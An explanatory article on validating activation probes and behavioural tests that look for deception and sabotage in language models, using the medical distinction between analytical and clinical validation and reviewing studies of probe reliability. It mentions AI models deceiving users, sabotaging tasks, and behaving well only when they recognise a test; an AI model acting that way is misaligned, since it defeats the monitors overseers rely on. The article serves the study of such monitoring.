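# Analytical and clinical validation of activation probes and behavioural tests

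## What do analytical and clinical validation mean for a test of an AI system?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to score some property, such as whether the model is stating a falsehood. A behavioural test puts the model in a constructed situation and scores what it writes or does, without using the model's internal computations. Researchers use both to look for deception, sabotage and other behaviour that would do harm in deployment, and a developer may rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model.

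A probe could return identical scores on identical transcripts and separate honest from dishonest answers in a laboratory data set almost without error, yet still fail to predict what the released model does. Behavioural tests can fail in the same way. So can blood tests and scans, which is why medicine validates tests in two stages. Analytical validation checks whether a test measures its signal accurately and repeatably, and clinical validation checks whether that signal identifies or predicts the condition that matters. Neither term has a standard meaning in AI evaluation. When applied to AI systems, analytical validation keeps its medical meaning, and clinical validation means showing that the signal from a probe or behavioural test identifies or predicts harmful behaviour in deployment.

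### The medical definitions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out their shared vocabulary for biomarkers in a glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as blood glucose or tumour size, that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment.

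Five of the glossary's definitions matter for AI:

- **Analytical validation** is the process of establishing that a test's performance characteristics are acceptable under a specified technical protocol, which may include how staff collect, handle and store the specimen.
- **Clinical validation** is the process of establishing that the test acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the "concept of interest", the aspect of a person's condition that the test exists to capture.
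- **Context of use** is a full and clear statement of how people will use the tool and for what purpose.
- **Clinical utility** is a conclusion about consequences: a given use will improve health on balance, or will at least supply useful information about diagnosis, treatment, management or prevention.
- **Qualification** is a conclusion that follows a formal regulatory process: within the stated context of use, people can rely on the tool to have a specific interpretation and application.

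The definition of analytical validation contains two details that are easy to lose. It covers accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as well as precision, so repeatability alone does not satisfy it. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms heavy every morning is perfectly repeatable and fails. The glossary also states that analytical validation "is not validation of the item's usefulness". The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010) had drawn the same line earlier. In its chapter *The Biomarker Evaluation Process*, the committee noted that "analytical performance" does not describe how well a biomarker correlates with clinical outcomes. (The committee used "qualification" for the evidence that links a biomarker to a disease, which is nearer to what BEST calls clinical validation. The BEST sense is the one to keep in mind.)

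Some of the confusion comes from the word "sensitivity", which has a different meaning at each stage. Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount of a substance that the assay can detect. Clinical sensitivity, as the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group explains, is the fraction of people with the disease, as judged by a reference diagnosis, who test positive. A laboratory can establish analytical sensitivity without knowing which patients have the disease.

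HDL cholesterol shows how far the answers can diverge. Laboratories have validated tests for it, and a low reading predicts heart disease. Casula, Colpani and colleagues (2021), in *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, report that in observational studies each additional 1 mg/dL was associated with a 2% lower risk of coronary artery disease in men and 3% in women. Drug companies therefore looked for ways to raise it. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by more than 70%, but its development stopped because patients on the drug had more cardiovascular events and more deaths, possibly through side effects on blood pressure and adrenal hormones. Niacin and evacetrapib also raised HDL cholesterol but did not reduce cardiovascular events when added to statins. The Institute of Medicine had already concluded that HDL cholesterol was usable for predicting risk, but that the data did not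 support using it as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for patients' outcomes in a drug trial.

So the same number, correctly measured, can be clinically valid in one context of use and not in another. According to the FDA training module *Biomarker Terminology*, the context of use determines the level of evidence that a biomarker needs. A developer who trains a model until its deception score drops is in much the same position as the company that developed torcetrapib, because the improved score doesn't establish whether the harm has gone down.

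### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector h. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and most probes read h from there. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled transcripts, for example of honest and dishonest answers, and then makes a series of choices.

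One choice that matters a good deal is which layer to probe. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes for deception did no better than chance in early layers, performed best in the middle ones and declined slightly towards the end. Some researchers fit a probe at every layer and report the best result. Others fix the layers in advance, as in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which used probes at six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

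The researcher also has to decide which tokens the probe reads. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the response, reasoning that by then the model has fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. A probe that reads many tokens needs a pooling rule to reduce their scores to one number. Suppose four tokens score −2, 5, −1 and −2. The mean is 0, the maximum is 5 and the last score is −2, so with a threshold of 1, only the maximum sets off an alarm. Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and attention pooling learns the weights from data. In a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues (2025), described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), attention, softmax and mean pooling gave the best results for probes that flag high-stakes conversations.

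Then comes the fitting. The simplest probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. With h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0.4) and b = −0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. In a real model h has hundreds or thousands of entries. The language model itself stays frozen, and the fitting procedure adjusts only w and b. The linear probe in *Telling FIBS* also divides w·h by a fixed scale, the typical size of h at that layer, and minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·s)), averaged over the training transcripts, with y = +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A falsehood that scores +2 costs about 0.13, and one that scores −2 costs about 2.13. The procedure therefore pushes falsehoods up and everything else down.

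Last, someone sets a threshold on s above which the probe raises an alarm. The weights w are only part of the test. Under BEST, a test, tool or instrument has three parts: the materials for measurement (for a probe, the inputs with their layer and tokens), the procedure for obtaining the measurement (the pooling and the formula), and the criteria for interpreting it (the threshold). Changing any of these results in a different instrument.

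### How a behavioural test works

A behavioural test begins with a scenario in which the model can show the behaviour of interest and the evaluator can easily recognise it if it occurs. In a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), the model acts as a stock trader, receives an inside tip, and afterwards has to account for its trades to a manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used this scenario to test deception probes.

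The evaluator then samples responses. A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same scenario can end differently on different runs, and one run is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Next, a judge scores each response. The judge may be a fixed rule, such as checking whether the agent deleted the log file, a human reader, or a second language model with written instructions. Finally, the evaluator combines the scores into a rate and compares it with the limit the decision requires.

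Averaging across scenarios can hide where a model misbehaves. If a test collects 20 responses in each of 50 scenarios and the judge flags 80 of the 1,000, the rate is 8%. The model could be misbehaving about 8% of the time in every scenario, or every time in four scenarios and never in the other 46, and a developer would want to know which. The wording, the sampling settings, the judge, the averaging and the limit are all part of the instrument, just as the layer and threshold are part of a probe.

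### Four statistics

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three dishonest transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The dishonest transcript scores higher in nine of the twelve possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

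AUROC describes the ranking across all possible thresholds, but a working monitor has to run at one of them. An **operating point** is a fixed alarm threshold together with the true-positive and false-positive rates it yields. In the same example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three dishonest transcripts and raises a false alarm on one of the four honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all three dishonest transcripts but raises false alarms on two honest ones.

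The **intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** applies to repeated measurements of the same items. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + noise variance)

Suppose a probe reads three transcripts twice each and returns (2, 4), (7, 5) and (8, 10). The noise variance is 2 and the between-transcript variance is 8, which gives an ICC of 0.8. (This is the simplest version of the ICC; others treat a constant shift between the two readings differently.) With the same noise but more similar transcripts, the readings might be (4, 6), (7, 5) and (6, 8). The ICC then falls to zero, because the transcripts no longer differ by more than the noise would produce on its own. An ICC therefore describes an instrument together with a set of items, and a figure from a very mixed set can overstate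 how reliably the instrument would distinguish more similar items.

**Cohen's kappa** similarly measures how far two judges' verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges read the same 100 responses and each flags 10 as harmful. Both flag 5 of the same responses, and neither flags 85, so they agree 90% of the time. Two judges who each flagged 10% at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

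ICC and kappa, used in this way, describe agreement between measurements, so they belong to analytical validation. AUROC and operating points can belong to either stage, depending on the labels. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the best layer of a small Gemma 3 model, 0.442 higher than that of a classifier that uses only which words the text contains. This is a strong result, and the comparison is a sensible check that the activations add information beyond those words. The labels record which responses in a research data set were honest and which were deceptive, so the AUROC is evidence that the probe measures its signal accurately on that data. For clinical evidence, the labels would have to record harm in deployment.

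### Mapping the terms, and a boundary between two kinds of fault

The medical vocabulary maps onto the two instruments as follows.

| Medicine | Activation probe | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The model version under examination, or a single conversation if the probe runs as a live monitor | The model version, with its standing instructions and tools |
| Specimen | Activations from stated layers and tokens, on stated inputs | Responses or action logs from stated scenarios |
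| Assay | The pooling rule and the formula for s | The judge or rule, and the method of averaging |
| Measured quantity | An internal state, such as representing a statement as false, for which s is the reading | How often the model shows the behaviour in situations of the stated kind |
| Cut-off | The alarm threshold | The highest acceptable rate |
| Reference outcome | Harmful behaviour in deployment, established without the probe | Harmful behaviour in deployment, established without the test |

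A fault in a test is analytical if something irrelevant to the measured quantity changes the reading. It is clinical if the instrument correctly measures a state or behaviour that is not associated with harm in deployment.

If every dishonest transcript in a training set happens to carry a certain tag in the prompt, the fitted probe may respond to the tag. Adding the tag to an honest transcript would then raise the score even though the model's honesty hadn't changed. This is an analytical fault, even if the AUROC is high. A probe without this fault could correctly pick out statements that the model represents as false and still have a clinical fault. Suppose that in deployment such statements appear mostly in fiction that users asked for, while the harm comes from errors the model represents as true. The probe would measure what it was designed to measure, but its score would not identify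 the harmful errors.

As a real example of analytical validation, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fitted a probe to activations recorded while a model judged whether a response was deceptive, then checked whether the same direction was active while the model generated deceptive responses. On one of the two models tested, changing the generating prompt shifted the probe's output as much as changing the label did. The paper also found that the largest component of the averaged activations tracked response length. For behavioural tests, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites moral judgements that shift dramatically when "Case 1" is relabelled "(A)".

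Medicine also treats interference as part of analytical validation. *A State-of-the-Art Roadmap for Biomarker-Driven Drug Development* lists it there, along with selectivity, and *The Biomarker Evaluation Process* calls for assay makers to identify interference from burst red blood cells, bilirubin and fat in the sample. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* applies a similar check to a probe. It uses honest and deceptive responses in each of eight writing styles, including pirate and Shakespearean, to test whether style interferes with the probe.

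The boundary between analytical and clinical faults is imprecise because what counts as an "irrelevant" change depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. If the evaluator claims only that a model misbehaves in 8% of runs under one exact wording, a different rate under another wording doesn't undermine the claim. But few evaluators want to make so narrow a claim, and if the claim covers "situations of this kind", a rate that jumps when the wording changes is an analytical fault. If a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test (evaluation awareness), the fault is clinical, because the test correctly recorded what the model did but the model behaves differently after release.

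### Reliability and validity in psychometrics

Some AI researchers borrow a similar pair of ideas, reliability and validity, from psychological testing instead of from medicine. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. Lin divides the reliability requirement into test-retest consistency, agreement between equivalent wordings ("parallel forms") and consistency among items that target the same trait. Validity concerns whether the scores mean what the tester thinks they mean.

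Analytical and clinical validation overlap with reliability and validity in psychology but don't match them exactly. Analytical validation requires accuracy as well as reliability, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms heavy is reliable but fails analytical validation. Clinical validation is closest to criterion validity, the relation between a score and an outcome outside the test. Construct validity, or whether a "deception" score measures deception at all, falls partly under each. The fault is analytical if the score tracks response length and clinical if it tracks a harmless kind of deception.

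A test's clinical validity depends partly on its analytical validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. An instrument with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore correlate at most 0.8 with even a perfectly recorded outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group likewise observes that very poor analytical performance necessarily diminishes clinical performance. But an instrument with a reliability of 1.0 may still have zero correlation with harm, because the inequality sets only an upper limit.

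Lin also argues that the evidence needed depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a language model to sort survey answers needs to show agreement with human coders or a gold standard. A researcher who says the model itself has some stable trait needs far more evidence, and Lin calls it a category error to support that claim with the kind of evidence used to validate the sorting.

### Where the analogy strains

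A clinical trial counts patients, but it is much less obvious whether an AI evaluation should count rows in a data set, prompts, tasks, whole sequences of an agent's actions, or models. Units of analysis should be independent of one another, and responses to the same scenario are not. With m responses per scenario, n responses carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) independent ones, where the ICC here measures how alike the responses within a scenario are. For 1,000 responses in groups of 20, an ICC of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 95 independent responses. In the case above, where a model always misbehaved in four scenarios and never in the rest, the ICC is close to 1, so the equivalent is about 50. If the claim is about models in general, the sample size is one, because all the responses come from the same model. Lin asks researchers to fix the unit in advance and to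 report the number of clusters along with the ICC.

Models can also change more abruptly than patients do. A developer can retrain a model, and a provider may update one silently without changing its name. Lin lists such silent updates among the reasons studies fail to replicate. Probes are especially vulnerable to updates because their weights are fitted to the activations of one particular version. There is no obvious medical precedent for deciding whether an update calls for a quick recalibration or for validation from the beginning.

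Analytical validation is also harder for probes than the medical comparison suggests. A chemist can check an HDL assay against a sample of known concentration. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* describes analytical accuracy as accuracy relative to a gold-standard assay "if one is available", but none is available for a state such as deceptive intent. Researchers instead use labels that record what they instructed the model to do, or how a judge assessed its answer.

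Unlike a blood sample, a model may also react to being tested. Some medical measurements have a similar problem. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that blood pressure varies with the conditions of measurement, such as whether it is taken at home or in a clinic, and says the way to identify hypertension is to take repeated readings outside the clinic.

The reference outcome causes the most trouble, because serious harm is hopefully rare. A test's positive predictive value is the proportion of people or transcripts testing positive that really have the condition, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group warns that it is difficult to make this high when the condition is uncommon. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, the probe would flag 90 of the 100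 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Reviewers can read the flagged conversations and sort them, but the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed are among roughly 990,000 that nobody has labelled. If the harm was a successful deception, the user may not know about it either.

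## Does an activation probe give the same reading twice?

A linear probe gives the same score whenever it receives the same activations, because its formula, s = w·h + b, contains nothing random. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, checked this by retraining 864 probes from stored activations with the same settings, and every accuracy figure was identical. So a reading changes only if the probe's weights w and b change or the activations h change. The training data, the random seed and the layer affect the weights. The wording of the input, the computer's rounding and the text the model generates affect the activations. Updating the model also changes the activations, but an existing probe keeps its old weights.

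Most of the measurements below come from probes for sentiment, spam, grammar and factual correctness. None comes from a probe trained on labels for deception or harm. The probes for factual correctness are the closest to a lie detector, which has to pick up something about what the model represents as true.

### Training sample and seed

A random seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same random choices. In probe training, the seed can determine which examples go into the training set, the starting values of w, and the order of the examples during fitting.

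Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, mainly varied the training set. They fitted probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in eleven language models, using three seeds to split the questions into training and test sets and keeping the data set and type of probe the same. For ten of the eleven models, the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was below 0.02. But when they trained on one data set and tested on another, the standard deviation was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Three runs with AUROCs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have that standard deviation, so a researcher who did only one of them might conclude that the probe was worse than guessing, weak or fairly good.

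Small training sets also make probes less repeatable. With ten labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With 400 examples, the average was 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.010.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, kept the examples fixed and varied only the training run. Their probes identified the understood subject of a verb, such as John as the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave". They tested each of 48 sentences with a probe trained on the other 47. Across three seeds, the largest standard deviation in accuracy for any model was 0.064, or about three of the 48 sentences.

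The seed matters here because there are far more activations than sentences, so many lists of weights separate the training sentences perfectly. The starting values influence which one the procedure finds. Cho and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which leaves a single best solution, and a fit that runs to completion reaches it from any starting values. Lu and colleagues used no such penalty and stopped after a fixed 100 passes through the data.

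These standard deviations describe a summary score, not whether the probes agree about individual cases. Two probes that are each 90% accurate could disagree on as many as 20% of transcripts if they make their mistakes on different ones.

### Choice of layer, and how it inflates a score

The choice of layer usually matters more than the seed. Cho and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.59 at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 halfway through and 0.87 at the last layer, using the same questions and the same type of probe each time.

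Probe scores differ little among layers close to the best one. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed every second layer of four models for whether a medical answer was correct. Typically, the confidence intervals of eight layers overlapped with the best layer's. This is reassuring about repeatability, since a neighbouring layer would probably have done about as well, but it also means that which layer scores best depends partly on luck. The reported score will partly reflect that luck if a researcher picks the layer using the same test set.

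The grammar benchmark shows how large this effect can be. Lu and colleagues reported the best accuracy over all layers and five combinations of token positions. A probe that merely guesses has a 9.7% chance of getting at least 29 of 48 sentences right. With 20 such probes guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets 29 or more right is 1 − 0.903²⁰, or 87%. The best probe for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B got exactly 29 right, so selection alone could explain its score. The best probe for Qwen3-14B got all 48 right, which selection alone could not explain. Lu and colleagues warn that their maximum carries "selection optimism".

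The scores of probes that do work rise too. Suppose k layers are equally good, each measured AUROC has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ. The best layer's score then exceeds the true value by, on average,

σ × √(1 − ρ) × c

where c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 layers. Mishra and colleagues used 200 test statements, which gives a σ of about 0.03. With independent errors, a true AUROC of 0.80 would therefore turn into a reported 0.853. In practice the errors at different layers are strongly correlated, because the probes score the same statements from related activations. With ρ = 0.9 the inflation is only 0.017, though this is still about as large as the variation between seeds in most of the models that Cho and colleagues tested.

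Choosing a probe's layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another avoids inflating the score. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) took a similar approach in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They chose layers using validation sets of simple true and false statements, then applied the probes to the role-play statements they wanted to study. Cho and colleagues chose layers by their performance on held-out data and appear to have reported the scores from that same data. They also ran a nested check, with separate data for choosing settings and for testing, and found little inflation. But according to their appendix, the check searched only over the number of dimensions the probe used, so it doesn't show whether their choice of layers inflated the scores.

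The reading also depends on which token is probed. With a logistic-regression probe for the sentiment of film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B, Khatri got 87.4% accuracy at the last token of the prompt and 75.4% at the twentieth generated token. Pooling rules should also differ in stability. In the earlier example with token scores of −2, 5, −1 and −2, suppose a small change in the text turns the 5 into a 0. The maximum then falls below the threshold of 1 and the alarm disappears, while the mean drops only from 0 to −1.25 and the last score stays the same. A change to the final token would instead affect the last score most.

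### Wording of the input

A truth probe should give similar readings for the same claim in a textbook and in a patient's message. To test this, Mishra and colleagues took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinical note and internet slang. The facts, the closing yes-or-no question and the token position stayed the same across all four styles.

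Probes trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on the textbook versions of the other 100. On the same 100 questions in the other three styles, the AUROC was 0.095 lower on average, and clinical notes caused the largest drop in all four models. A second set of rewrites, by Gemini 3 Flash, gave a drop of 0.079, so the effect doesn't depend on one rewriting model. The average drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 under three different rules for picking the layer. Training on a mixture of all four styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by about 0.061.

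For a live monitor, the AUROC may understate the problem. Mishra and colleagues also found the threshold that best balanced true and false positives in each style. For one model, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who set the threshold on textbook prose could therefore get far too many alarms, or far too few, once users wrote differently, even if the probe still ranked most true statements above most false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved a truth probe from plain text to chat-formatted text. The format shifted the scores of both true and false statements, so they compared differences between scores instead of raw values.

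Cho and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, but their test was less demanding. They put openings such as "The answer is:" in front of each answer, and the rewording accounted for only about 5% of the variance in the part of the activations that their probe used. The probe took its activations from the last token, and every version of an answer ended in the same words.

### Numerical precision and batch size

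The same text can produce different activations on different runs because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. On a graphics processor, the order of addition can depend on the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. A server may change the batch size as demand changes. Activations can also differ between number formats, because bfloat16 stores fewer significant digits than float16, which stores fewer than float32.

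Khatri measured how much this affects probes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The study varied the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the number format (float32, bfloat16 or float16) while keeping the weights, inputs, software and seed fixed. The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or spam texts from ordinary ones. They used activations from four depths and four token positions (the last prompt token and the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens). Khatri discarded the results for Gemma in float16, where the activations had grown too large for the format to represent, which left 768 probes. Each was trained at batch size 4 in one format and tested in every other available configuration.

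The probes were very stable at the last token of the prompt, where both runs have processed the same text. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 tests, and in 74% of them it didn't change at all. Khatri also compared individual verdicts from final-layer probes between pairs of runs and found that 0.076% flipped. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.14% of verdicts in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16. In float32, it flipped none in 201,960 comparisons, which covered both the prompt and generation.

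The rounding errors changed the activations by about 1% in bfloat16, but most verdicts stayed the same because their scores were too far from the threshold for this change to move them across it.

### Why accuracy hides flipped verdicts

Accuracy can understate how many of a probe's verdicts change between two runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a probe classifies the same 1,000 messages twice, and the second time 15 verdicts go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, but 27 verdicts have changed, a flip rate of 2.7%. If *a* of *n* verdicts go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by (*b* − *a*)/*n*, while the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

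This is close to what Khatri found at the twentieth generated token, where accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average and 2.76% of verdicts flipped. The table gives the results at all four positions. Its third and fourth columns separate cases where the two runs had the same tokens at every position checked from cases where at least one token differed.

| Position of the probe | All verdicts that flipped | Flipped, same tokens | Flipped, different tokens | Average change in accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
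|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points | 0.999 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points | 0.981 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points | 0.965 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points | 0.941 |

The flips show up even less in AUROC than in accuracy. AUROC never moved by more than 0.05 percentage points, because most of the cases that crossed the threshold were already close to it and their rank hardly changed. The flips were also balanced between the two classes, so a monitor with this behaviour would gain about as many false alarms as it lost detections. That may be of little help to someone deciding what to do about a particular conversation.

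### Changes in the generated text

The table shows that when a verdict flips during generation, it is usually because the model has written different text. At the twentieth token, about 96% of the flips came from the roughly one-fifth of cases in which the text had diverged.

Rounding can change the text because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, and the top two candidates are often nearly tied. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the model's first generated token in 2.1% of cases, 15 times as often as it changed a probe's verdict on the same activations. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. By the twentieth token, the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases.

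These results all come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Khatri did not test random sampling, which deployed models often use and which makes the text diverge much more often. Once the text had diverged, the flip rate at the twentieth token was between 12.5% and 15.8%, whichever change of batch size or format was responsible. The rate may therefore be similar under sampling, but sampled texts could also differ more from each other than these did.

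Whether such a flip is an error depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. In Khatri's experiment, the correct label depended on the original review or message, so if the verdict changed, one of the two verdicts was wrong. But a deception probe that scores responses should change its verdict if the model answers honestly in one run and lies in the next. A developer can separate the two cases by saving a transcript and running the same text through the model again. Any change in the score is then measurement noise. If the developer instead regenerates the response from the same prompt, the score can also vary because the model behaves differently, which affects behavioural tests as well.

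A probe's score also depends on who wrote the text. Researchers often train and test probes on answers that they supply to the model, because they already know which ones are correct. On multiple-choice questions, Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.957 with supplied answers and 0.688 with answers that Qwen2-7B had generated itself. A high score on a prepared data set may therefore be a poor guide to how the probe will perform on a model's own output.

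### Updates to the model

After an update, a developer can keep the old probe or train a new one on the same labelled statements. To compare the two, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A cosine of 1 means that the probes use the same direction in the activations, and 0 means that their directions are perpendicular.

Sturgeon and colleagues made this comparison for truth probes, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, after several kinds of fine-tuning. Some versions learned to play a historical figure, such as Darwin, from 300 question-and-answer examples. For these, the paper reports a cosine of about 0.97 in one place and an average of 0.82 across 15 characters in another (angles of about 14° and 35°), and it is not clear why the figures differ. A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written description of a character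 and on self-descriptions in that character's voice, gave an average of 0.40. The cosine was about 0.58 for a version with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely.

A rough estimate of an old probe's performance at these angles assumes that the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions and that activations are equally noisy in every direction. If a new probe has an AUROC of 0.95, an old probe would have an AUROC of about 0.94 at a cosine of 0.97 with the new one, about 0.83 at 0.58, and about 0.75 at 0.40. Real activations are not equally noisy in every direction, so a low cosine is a reason to retest the old probe but doesn't prove that it has failed.

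If the score changes, the developer has to work out whether the model now represents the statement differently or the old probe no longer fits the model. Sturgeon and colleagues dealt with this by training a new probe for each fine-tuned model and rescaling its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. On that scale, the scores of false statements from a historical character's era rose by only 0.05 after the simple role-play training, while in the misaligned model, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The original probe gave an equal or larger rise for the misaligned model, so that finding doesn't depend on which probe they used.

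Another of their findings depends on which probe is used. After the more intensive character training, the new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era had rejected, but the original probe did not. The behavioural evidence supported the new probes, since the retrained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did. Without that evidence, it would have been hard to tell whether to trust the new probes or the original.

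These were all modified versions of the same base model. A probe can fail completely when applied to a different model. When Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2-Medium probe to the smaller GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.50, and transfers between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48.

### When several things change at once

The ICC shows how these sources of variation combine. Suppose that real differences between transcripts add a variance of 8 to a probe's scores. Running the same probe on the same saved text in float32 adds essentially no variance, so the ICC is 1. If retraining with a new seed adds a variance of 1 and rewording the prompt adds 2, the ICC is 8/11, or 0.73. If regenerating the response adds another 5, the ICC falls to 8/16, or 0.5. All three figures would be correct for this imaginary probe, but a developer who saw only the first would overestimate how stable its readings were in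 use.

That calculation assumes that the sources of variation don't interact, but they may. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied their plain-text truth probe to chat-formatted statements in Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC at layer 56 was still 0.92. At layers 24 to 30 it fell to chance, although their search for good layers had selected both layer 30 and layer 56. A test of layers in one format, followed by a test of formats at one layer, could easily miss this. For deception and harm probes, the informative experiment would vary seed, layer and wording together and measure how often individual verdicts change.

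Safety probes may well be less stable than the sentiment and spam probes in Khatri's study. As Khatri points out, safety probes have to work at low false-alarm rates on harder material, where more cases lie close to the threshold and a small change in the activations is more likely to flip a verdict. The study trained each probe with only one seed, so it doesn't show how its flip rates compare with the effect of retraining. It also used models of no more than 8 billion parameters and batches of no more than 16, which is small for a commercial service.

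## Does a behavioural test give the same result twice?

A developer can run a probe again on a saved transcript, but running a behavioural test again means getting the model to write a new response. The result can change for four reasons:

- The model samples different words.
- The evaluator words or formats the scenario differently.
- The judge scores the same response differently.
- The software around the model changes. This includes its tools, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the version of the model that a provider serves under an unchanged name.

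Test-retest reliability is the consistency of results when the same test is repeated. It reflects variation from sampling, the judge and any unnoticed change in the software. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of results between equivalent versions of a test, and it reflects variation from wording and format.

An evaluator can separate the sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. Rescoring saved responses with the same judge shows how much the judge's scores vary. Generating new responses with the same settings adds the effect of sampling, and rewording the scenario adds the effect of wording. Repeating the original test a month later may reveal that the software has changed.

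### Stable rates and unstable verdicts

Suppose a model sabotages its task in 2% of runs. A single run will usually look safe, and even 100 runs have a 13% chance of containing no sabotage (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If two evaluators each did 35 runs, there would be about an even chance that only one of them would see sabotage, even though they tested the same model and neither made a mistake. The test should estimate the sabotage rate, which is a stable property of the model.

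If the judge gives two different labels to the same transcript, the noise comes from the test. An evaluator should try to remove that noise but keep the model's own randomness, because users will encounter it after release. This affects the choice of temperature, the setting that controls how random each token is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often. Testing at 0 makes verdicts more repeatable, but if the released model runs at 1.0, the test measures behaviour at a setting that no user will have.

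A low ICC means that single verdicts don't reliably distinguish the scenarios, but the overall rate can still be reliable. For example, if the model misbehaves in 2% of runs in every scenario, the scenarios don't differ and the ICC of single verdicts is 0, but 1,000 runs would still be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about one percentage point.

### Seeds and temperature

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision to refuse a harmful request changes between runs. Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and ran each request 20 times on each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

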